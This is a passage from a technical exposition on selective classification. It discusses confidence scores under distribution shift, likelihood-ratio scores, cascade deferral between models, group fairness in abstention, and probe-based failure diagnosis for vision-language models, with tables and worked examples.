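| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.017 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.018 | 1.001 |
| Violations | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the later ratings, withholding predictions based on the rating count led to as many violations as withholding them at random. Doku's explanation is that the count measures missing data, which is the main problem with a new user, but can't detect a change in taste. A user with 200 old ratings gets a high score even if those ratings no longer reflect what the user likes.

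The size of a rise in RMSE is better evidence than the number of violations, because random withholding alone changed the RMSE by up to 0.003 in one step. With the rating count as the confidence score, RMSE rose by 0.014 as the share withheld went from 10% to 25%, and it ended higher than it was with no abstention.

Doku then tried to repair the rule by updating its thresholds on recent ratings while keeping the same score. It divided the later ratings into four blocks of 5,000 and recalibrated the thresholds for each block after the first on the block before it. In those three blocks, recalibration made almost no difference, with 9 violations against 10 for the fixed rule, as one would expect when the problem is how the score ranks cases. Doku reports that updating made matters slightly worse overall, with 14 violations against 11, but the whole difference comes from the first block, which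 had no earlier block to recalibrate on.

The better repairs changed the score. The recency score kept the RMSE nearly flat after 10%, and the ensemble lowered it to 1.001, but neither removed every violation. Adding rating counts to the recency features worsened the results, producing three or four violations depending on the model that combined them. In one of those models, the rating count had the most influence and obscured the time information. A designer who suspects drift should therefore compare scores on recent marked answers before adjusting any threshold. Doku acknowledges that the evidence on drift comes mainly from this one dataset.

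### Likelihood-ratio scores

A confidence score can also start to rank inputs wrongly under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each one stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs may recognise a sketch of a cat less reliably than its softmax confidence suggests. An optimal score would stay optimal under covariate shift, but real scores only approximate one, and the approximation may be poor for inputs unlike the training data.

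*Know When to Abstain* tries to improve the approximation by directly estimating the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c and p_w are the densities of right and wrong answers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by this ratio is optimal. The densities can include shifted inputs, so the same argument covers them. But a designer still has to estimate the ratio from examples, and the paper uses training examples, which come from before the shift.

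One of its scores, Δ-KNN, compares distances between the network's internal features. The score is log(v/u), where u is the distance from an input to its kth nearest correctly classified example and v is the distance to its kth nearest misclassified one. An input with u = 2 and v = 3 scores 0.41, and one with u = 4 and v = 3 scores −0.29. In the tests, the score averages the log distances to the k nearest examples of each kind, which worked slightly better. Δ-MDS instead fits Gaussian distributions to the features of the correctly classified and misclassified examples and compares the input's distances to them.

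Both scores are optimal under assumptions that real data meet only roughly. Δ-MDS is optimal only if the features follow the Gaussian distributions, and Δ-KNN only as the number of examples grows without limit. The paper also adds each score to the logit margin.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, in per cent. Lower is better. Each figure is an average over ordinary ImageNet and three tests that mix it with newly collected photographs, sketches or artificially corrupted images. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and EVA is a conventional image classifier.

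| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 11.5 | 5.43 |
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance | 13.1 | 5.56 |
| Logit margin | 7.39 | 4.11 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 6.43 | 4.00 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 6.51 | 3.86 |

Comparing right with wrong examples worked much better than measuring distance to the training data alone, and reduced the area for CLIP from 13.1 to 7.32. But the logit margin, which needs no examples, accounts for most of the improvement over softmax confidence.

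The gains also appear on unshifted inputs. For CLIP, adding Δ-KNN to the margin reduced the area by 18% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on the mixture with corrupted images. For EVA, adding Δ-MDS reduced it by 3% on ordinary ImageNet and 7% on the mixture. On Amazon reviews from new users, the best combination scored 13.6, barely better than the 13.9 for softmax confidence. For the image models, the combined scores are better in general, and some of their advantage remains under the shift.

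Δ-KNN doesn't need many labelled examples. With 1% of the labelled images, Δ-KNN plus the margin still beat the margin alone for CLIP on ImageNet, at 4.58 against 4.83 (lower is better). With about one image per class, the two were equal. A designer could therefore refit the score on a small set of labelled inputs from the new setting, which would address the broken order more directly than a new threshold.

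### Inputs for which no class is right

An animal classifier given a photograph of a bicycle will still name an animal, so its answer has no chance of being correct. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, include such inputs in generalised selective classification. In this framework, the model should withhold any answer that is likely to be wrong, whether the input is ordinary, altered or from an unknown class, and it should use the same score for all three.

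Out-of-distribution detection aims to find inputs unlike the training data, which is different from finding inputs the model will get wrong. Suppose a model gets 72 of 80 ordinary images right and 10 of 20 blurred ones. A perfect detector of blurred images would reject all 20, including the 10 the model gets right, and the model would answer the 80 ordinary images with a selective risk of 10%. With a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model could also answer 80 images, but with no errors.

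Liang and colleagues tested confidence scores on EVA by adding 17,256 images from unknown classes to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. If the model answers for every image, more than a quarter of its answers must be wrong. The table gives the average selective risk, in per cent, over coverages up to 10% and over all coverages.

| Test images | Coverage range | Logit margin | Softmax confidence | Nearest-neighbour distance |
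|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Up to 10% | 0.16 | 3.20 | 0.99 |
| | All | 2.39 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
| With corrupted images | Up to 10% | 0.24 | 4.52 | 1.22 |
| | All | 4.77 | 5.93 | 6.78 |
| With unknown classes | Up to 10% | 1.04 | 13.1 | 1.18 |
| | All | 11.7 | 12.6 | 10.8 |

When the inputs included unknown classes, a very strict threshold on softmax confidence barely helped, because selective risk rose almost to its level when the model answered everything as coverage approached zero. The margin avoided this, perhaps because images from unknown classes tend not to produce one logit well above the rest. But over all coverages it beat softmax confidence by less than one percentage point, and the nearest-neighbour distance did better than both.

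The margin was also far better than softmax confidence on ordinary ImageNet at low coverage, so part of the problem is that EVA's softmax confidence is a poor score even without a shift. The margin was no better overall than softmax confidence on wildlife photographs from new locations or Amazon reviews from new users. Liang and colleagues also combined all three kinds of image in one test, but the test included 19 corrupted versions of each ImageNet photograph. Images from unknown classes made up less than 2% of the total, so the result mostly reflects the corrupted images.

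A likelihood-ratio score may not solve the problem either. An input far from all the examples might have u = 20 and v = 21, which gives a Δ-KNN score of 0.05. That is higher than the −0.29 of an input close to known errors, although the examples provide almost no information about inputs of this kind. Still, *Know When to Abstain* reports that its scores also did best in tests with unfamiliar classes.

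When some new inputs belong to no class the model knows, whether a new threshold is enough depends on how many of them score highly. Suppose a model answers 60% of familiar inputs with a selective risk of 2%, and 10% of new inputs belong to no known class. If 5% of those pass the threshold, the selective risk rises to 2.9%, and a slightly stricter threshold may bring it back to 2%. If half of them pass, the risk rises to 10.3%, and the designer probably needs to find a score that better separates them from familiar inputs, or add classes to the model.

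Liang and colleagues compare scores directly on the test images and leave the choice of threshold to future work. A designer who wants a threshold with a guarantee can include inputs from unknown classes in the calibration sample, in the proportion expected in use, and count every answer to them as an error. The binomial bound then covers these inputs too, as long as their proportion and kinds stay the same.

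## When does the decision need a different number, or several?

A choice between two actions depends on one number, the difference between their expected values. Chow's rule uses only the probability that the answer is correct, because it assumes that abstaining has the same value on every input. If that value varies, confidence may be the wrong number. With more than two actions, the system may need several differences.

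The loss from abstaining can depend on the true answer. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, referring a healthy patient to a radiologist has a loss of 0.1, and referring a sick one has a loss of 0.3 because of the delay. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, the expected loss is p for answering "healthy", 1 − p for answering "sick", and 0.1 + 0.2p for a referral. The model should therefore answer "healthy" when p is at most 0.125 and "sick" when p is at least 0.75. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) gives the same limits for these losses.

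A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer if its diagnosis is "sick" and abstain if it is "healthy". No single threshold on confidence can do that, but two limits on p can. If the costs change, only the limits have to change. Casacuberta and Kanade tested this on 10,000 artificial examples, using one predictor and calculating new limits for each set of costs. With the costs above, the average loss was 0.144, against 0.198 for a decision tree trained for those costs. The tree answered only 2.5% of inputs, so it was a weak comparison.

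### Passing a question to a second model

A cascade first runs a model that uses little compute, then passes some inputs to a model that uses more. Usually it passes on the inputs where the first model has low confidence. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) work out when this is the best rule.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the first and second models are right on an input, and let c be the cost of running the second model, with the cost of an error set at 1. Keeping the first answer has an expected cost of 1 − q₁. Passing the input on has an expected cost of 1 − q₂ + c. The system should therefore pass it on exactly when

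q₂ − q₁ > c.

Here are two inputs with c = 0.1:

| Input | q₁ | q₂ | Gain, q₂ − q₁ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Keep the first answer |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Pass it on |

The first model is less likely to be right on input 1, but the second model is no better there. Any threshold on q₁ that sends input 2 to the second model also sends input 1. If the two inputs are equally common, the best rule has an expected loss of 0.275 per input, and the best threshold on q₁ has an expected loss of 0.325. This gap of 0.05 would remain even if the first model's confidence were perfectly accurate, because the best decision also depends on q₂.

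If the designer instead limits the share of inputs that the second model may process, the system should send that model the inputs with the largest gain, up to the limit. The exchange argument for a required coverage applies here too, with the gain in place of the correctness probability.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

Lemma 4.1 of Jitkrittum and colleagues shows that a threshold on q₁ is as good as the optimal rule, at every share of inputs passed on, if q₁ and q₁ − q₂ rank the inputs in the same order. They describe this condition as "if and only if", but they prove only the "if", and the converse is false. Suppose the second model's probability of being right is always 0.1 higher than the first's. Then q₁ − q₂ is the same on every input while q₁ varies, so the two orders differ. A threshold on q₁ is still optimal, because accuracy depends only on the share of inputs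 passed on.

The only requirement is that whenever one input has a larger gain than another, it also has a lower q₁. The converse need not hold. This is the condition for an optimal score in Chow's problem, with the gain as the quantity to rank.

The simplest case that meets this condition is a second model that is equally reliable on every input, so that the gain is a constant minus q₁. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is an expert who is always right. But q₂ can also vary. If the second model raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8 on hard inputs and from 0.9 to 0.95 on easy ones, the gains are 0.3 and 0.05, so the hard inputs should still go to the second model first. Two general-purpose models trained on the same data may often behave roughly like this, which would explain why cascades based on confidence usually work well.

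Even then, the threshold depends on the second model. If that model has a 95% chance of being right on every input and c = 0.1, the system should send it the inputs with q₁ below 0.85. Chow's rule with the same c would put the threshold at 0.90.

### A specialist, noisy labels and rare classes

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence can be a poor guide, and tested each with image classifiers.

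The first model's confidence may not be enough when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model was a small network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The second was a larger network trained on every image from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the other images. A threshold on the first model's confidence sends the second model many difficult non-dog images, which it is bad at recognising. Comparing the two models' confidences gave significantly higher accuracy than using the first model's alone, for the same share of images passed on, when the second model was trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images. The comparison was hardly better when the second model was trained on all of them.

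If an image's label is random, with all 100 classes equally likely, both models have a 1% chance of matching it. The first model's low confidence then causes the system to run the second model, even though it can't do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues created this situation by giving random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of the classes in CIFAR-100.

The mix of classes may also change after training. In this test, the common classes had 500 training images each and the rare ones had 50, but all classes were equally frequent in the test set. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, so passing those images to it brought a larger gain than the first model's confidence indicated.

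Comparing the two confidences requires running both models on every input, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gain from using the second model, given only the first model's output. The network received the entropy, the ten largest class probabilities and the predicted class. In one version, the training target was 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right and 0 otherwise. The average of this target on an input is exactly q₂ − q₁, so a regression that minimises squared error estimates the difference the decision depends on.

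These learned rules beat confidence in all three situations, but they gained little or nothing with two general-purpose models and clean labels. The predicted class probably mattered in the dog experiment because the network could use it to learn to send the second model only the images that the first model took for dogs, which confidence alone can't identify.

A learned rule can also overfit. When the second model was trained on 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict, and one learned rule did well on its training images but not on new ones, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. If nothing in the first model's output predicts where the second will succeed, the best estimate of q₂ is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to a threshold on confidence.

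Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the extra loss from a learned rule is at most twice the root-mean-square error of its estimated gain. The factor of two can be dropped. The rule makes a wrong decision only when the estimated and true gains lie on opposite sides of c. The loss from that decision is the distance from the true gain to c, which is smaller than the error in the estimate. An estimate with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 therefore adds at most 0.05 to the average loss.

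### Adding a third action

Suppose the system can also send the input to a person. A right answer from either model is worth 1, running the second model subtracts 0.1, and sending the input to a person is worth 0.80 after accounting for that person's time.

| Input | q₁ | q₂ | Value of first answer | Value of passing on | Value of a person | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | First answer |
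| 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Second model |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Person |

Inputs 3, 4 and 5 each need a different action, but inputs 4 and 5 have the same q₁, inputs 3 and 4 have the same q₂, and inputs 3 and 5 have the same gain. So none of these numbers is enough alone, but any two are. A designer could still compress the result into one number by coding the three actions as 1, 2 and 3. The system would need estimates of both probabilities to compute that code, and the code would have to be recomputed if the costs changed.

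### Groups of people

With a fixed cost of abstaining, Chow's rule is the same for everyone, but its effects can differ between groups. Casacuberta and Kanade cite a finding by Jones and colleagues from 2021 that some forms of selective classification magnify disparities between groups. This example shows how that can happen:

| Group | Inputs | Accuracy on all inputs | Inputs with a high score | Accuracy on those |
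|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 800 | 90% | 600 | 98% |
| Smaller | 200 | 80% | 50 | 80% |

If the model answers only high-scoring inputs, its overall accuracy rises from 88% to 97%. But the accuracy gap between the larger and smaller groups grows from 10 to 18 percentage points, and the model answers 75% of inputs from the larger group and only 25% from the smaller one. The score separates right from wrong answers in the larger group but not in the smaller one.

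A better score might not help. Suppose every input in the smaller group has a correctness probability of 0.80, and the 200 low-scoring inputs in the larger group have 0.66. At 65% coverage, the optimal order still gives 600 answers to the larger group and 50 to the smaller. The gap comes from the objective, which counts errors regardless of who receives them. A designer who wants to limit selective risk within each group generally needs a separate threshold for each, so the decision uses group membership as well as the score.

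Casacuberta and Kanade describe a case in which one score and one pair of limits work for many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. There are two possible labels, 0 and 1, and the designer chooses a small tolerance ε and a family of simple classifiers. The system has to meet two requirements:

- It answers at most a share ε of all inputs wrongly.
- In each group, it abstains almost as rarely as the best error-free rule built from the chosen family. The excess is at most a share ε of all inputs, and the best rule can differ from group to group.

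The score h estimates the probability that the label is 1. It must be calibrated and also multiaccurate, meaning that its average matches the average label, within a tolerance, on each of many specified sets of inputs. Here the sets are the parts of each group where a classifier from the family answers 1. The model answers 1 if h is at least 1 − ε, answers 0 if h is at most ε, and otherwise abstains.

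In the part of a group where the best error-free rule answers 1, every label is 1, so multiaccuracy forces h to be close to 1 on average. For ε = 0.05, the theorem requires a tolerance of ε²/8, or about 0.0003. The average error would exceed this tolerance if h were more than 0.05 below 1 in this part on over 0.6% of all inputs, so the model answers nearly everything there. The same argument applies where the best rule answers 0, and calibration keeps the answers accurate overall.

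The limits on h don't depend on which group someone is in, because training has already built the relevant information about the groups into the score. The guarantee has two weaknesses. Its limit on wrong answers applies to the whole population, so with ε = 0.05, half of a group that makes up 10% of the population could get wrong answers. It also compares the model only with error-free rules. If the labels in a group are noisy, such a rule may have to abstain on the whole group, and then a model that never answers anyone in that group meets the second requirement. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their algorithms on artificial data.

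### Finding out what went wrong

A system that withholds an answer may still have to choose what to do next. It could ask for another photograph if the first is too blurred, or check the positions of the objects if the model has confused left and right. The right action depends on what went wrong, and Prakash and colleagues argue that one confidence score can't identify that.

Their Proposition 1 applies the reasoning of Theorem 2 to the type of failure. Suppose that among answers with a confidence of 0.6, half are right, 30% confuse a spatial relation and 20% give an object the wrong colour. The best guess from confidence alone is "no failure", and it is wrong half the time. Similarly, Corollary 3 shows that if the score doesn't determine which correction is safe, no rule based on the score alone can always choose the safe one.

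Theorem 1 describes how extra measurements could help with diagnosis but not with abstention. It assumes that these measurements help predict the type of failure while confidence does not, and that they add no information about correctness once confidence is known. The best abstention rule then needs only confidence. For example, two answers may each have a 0.6 chance of being right, but one would fail because of blur and the other because of a confused relation. The system should give both answers or withhold both, but choose a different repair for each.

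The theorem shows that such cases are possible, but not that they are common. It also requires that the measurements sometimes change which type of failure is most likely. If blur is always the most likely cause, whatever the measurements show, the best guess is always "blur" and the measurements don't make it more accurate.

### Three probes

Prakash and colleagues take three measurements by changing the input and running the model again. They call these measurements "probes", a term also used for unrelated classifiers on internal activations.

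- Visual sensitivity, V, measures how much the answer and its confidence change when the image is blurred, cropped, darkened or noisy.
- Confidence retention, L, is the model's confidence with a blank image divided by its original confidence, with a maximum of 1.
- Grounding instability, A, measures how much the answer and its confidence change when the model first has to describe the image. For questions about spatial relations, it also rises if the model gives the same answer after the relation is reversed, for example from "left" to "right".

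Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes", with a confidence of 0.90, when asked whether a traffic cone is to the left of a car. One of the four damaged images changes the answer, and the average change in confidence is 0.10. V is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23. With a blank image, the confidence is 0.81, so L is 0.90. When the model describes the image first, its answer stays the same and its confidence changes by 0.10, but it also says "yes" when asked whether the cone is to the right. A is therefore 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64. The high value of A correctly points to the spatial relation, although L is higher.

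Prakash and colleagues ran four open models on 14,610 questions each, and L was the largest of the three numbers in 99.7% of the 58,440 outputs. They also made stronger changes to the image or the question to test whether each number responds mainly to its own kind of disturbance. It did in only 18 of 48 tests. Five of those 18 concern A, and they provide almost no evidence because A changed by 0.003 or less in each. Prakash and colleagues therefore treat the three numbers as a joint profile of the model's behaviour and don't claim that each one isolates a cause.

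### What the failure labels measure

Prakash and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the type of failure. On the pooled data, AUROC was much higher with the probes than with confidence alone. The controls in the last three rows show why this result is misleading. They use a different split of the data and a similar type of classifier.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
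| Confidence | 0.78 |
| Three probes | 0.95 |
| Three probes and confidence | 0.97 |
| Name of the benchmark | 0.976 |
| Benchmark, model and confidence | 0.986 |
| Benchmark, model, confidence and probes | 0.991 |

The name of the benchmark predicts the failure label better than the probes do, because the label largely depends on the benchmark. Every question in POPE, which asks whether an object is present, is labelled "object hallucination", and every question in VSR, which tests spatial relations, is labelled "spatial". In the pooled data, right answers have these labels too, so the classifier is mostly recognising the kind of question.

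Once the classifier is given the benchmark, the model and the confidence, adding the probes improves its score by only 0.005. That score had little room to improve, but the probes also added little in a stricter test with plenty of room. When Prakash and colleagues relabelled every right answer as "no failure", the probes raised AUROC only from 0.847 to 0.853. They helped more with the less common labels. Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight, rose from 0.308 to 0.348.

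The probes look more useful within a single benchmark, but the labels there also describe the questions. AUROC rose from 0.634 with confidence to 0.769 with the probes on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, and from 0.707 to 0.817 on VizWiz, the collection of real users' questions. The HallusionBench figures measure how well each method separates questions about attributes from questions about objects, whether or not the model answered them correctly.

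On VizWiz, the probes separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, which could matter for abstention itself if the safe-answer label depends on answerability. However, the models could reply "unanswerable", and they were right on 77% of the unanswerable questions. A model that gives that reply would naturally give it again when the image is blank. The probes, which take six extra runs of the model, may therefore be detecting something the system could read directly from the reply.

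A small human study comes closer to testing diagnosis. Three annotators judged the likely source of the problem in each of 200 outputs, without seeing the probe results. They agreed only modestly, and 87 cases were still unclear after they discussed their disagreements. In the 107 cases with a clear source, the probes predicted it with an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.43 for confidence. Choosing the probe with the highest value relative to its usual range matched the human judgement in 36% of these cases, whereas always guessing a failure to connect the question with the image would have matched it in 66%.

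### Folding the probes into confidence

Prakash and colleagues also tried to improve the abstention score by reducing confidence when the probes gave high values. They tested three formulas with fixed weights. For all four models, each formula was worse than confidence alone at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The best of the three lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL.

One formula multiplies confidence by 1 − max(V, L, A). L is usually close to 1, which makes this factor close to zero, so tiny differences in L can outweigh large differences in confidence. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and an L of 0.999 scores 0.00095, while one with a confidence of 0.60 and an L of 0.99 scores 0.006 and ranks higher. Across all the data, 23% of answers were wrong, but the error rate was 29% among the 5% of answers that this formula ranked highest. Among the top 5% ranked by confidence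 alone, it was 1.8%.

These results are evidence against the formulas, not against combining the signals. A system can learn the weights from marked answers, as in the earlier combination of entropy with a probe, and ignore any signal that doesn't help. Prakash and colleagues say they did not test learned combinations, but two of their diagnostic experiments amount to such a test. Every failure on POPE is an "object error", so a classifier that separates "object error" from "no failure" is predicting whether the answer is wrong. Adding the probes to confidence raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.860. On VSR, a much smaller benchmark, it rose from 0.722 to 0.735.

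The POPE result also shows that an assumption of Theorem 1 doesn't hold there. The probes contain information about correctness that confidence lacks, so they could improve the decision about whether to answer as well as the diagnosis.

### Choosing a correction

The last experiment used the probes to choose a correction. If V was unusually high, the system sharpened the image. If L was unusually high, it told the model to rely only on what was visible in the image. If A was unusually high, it told the model to describe the image or check the relation. The alternative was to tell the model to think step by step on every question.

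A correction can repair wrong answers, but it can also break right ones. If a is the original accuracy, the new accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × fix rate − a × break rate,

where the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that become right and the break rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. When a model is usually right, it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to repair.

Qwen3-VL originally answered 297 of the 340 VSR questions correctly, an accuracy of 87.4%. The step-by-step instruction corrected 8 wrong answers but made 46 correct answers wrong, which lowered accuracy to 76.2%. The matched corrections fixed 9 answers and spoiled 8, for an accuracy of 87.6%. Choosing the correction avoided most of the damage, but it gained only one question over leaving the answers alone.

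Over all 58,440 outputs, leaving the answers alone gave the highest accuracy, 76.6%, compared with 75.9% for the matched corrections and 75.7% for the step-by-step instruction. At that starting accuracy, a correction raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than about 3.3 times the share of right answers it breaks. The matched corrections fixed 10.0% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones, a ratio of 2.6.

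Both policies corrected every answer, including those very likely to be right. Correcting an answer or leaving it alone is another choice between two actions, and the better action depends on how the correction changes the probability of being right. Among answers that are right 40% of the time, a correction raises accuracy if its fix rate is more than two thirds of its break rate. A system could therefore use confidence to decide whether to correct an answer, and the probes to decide how.
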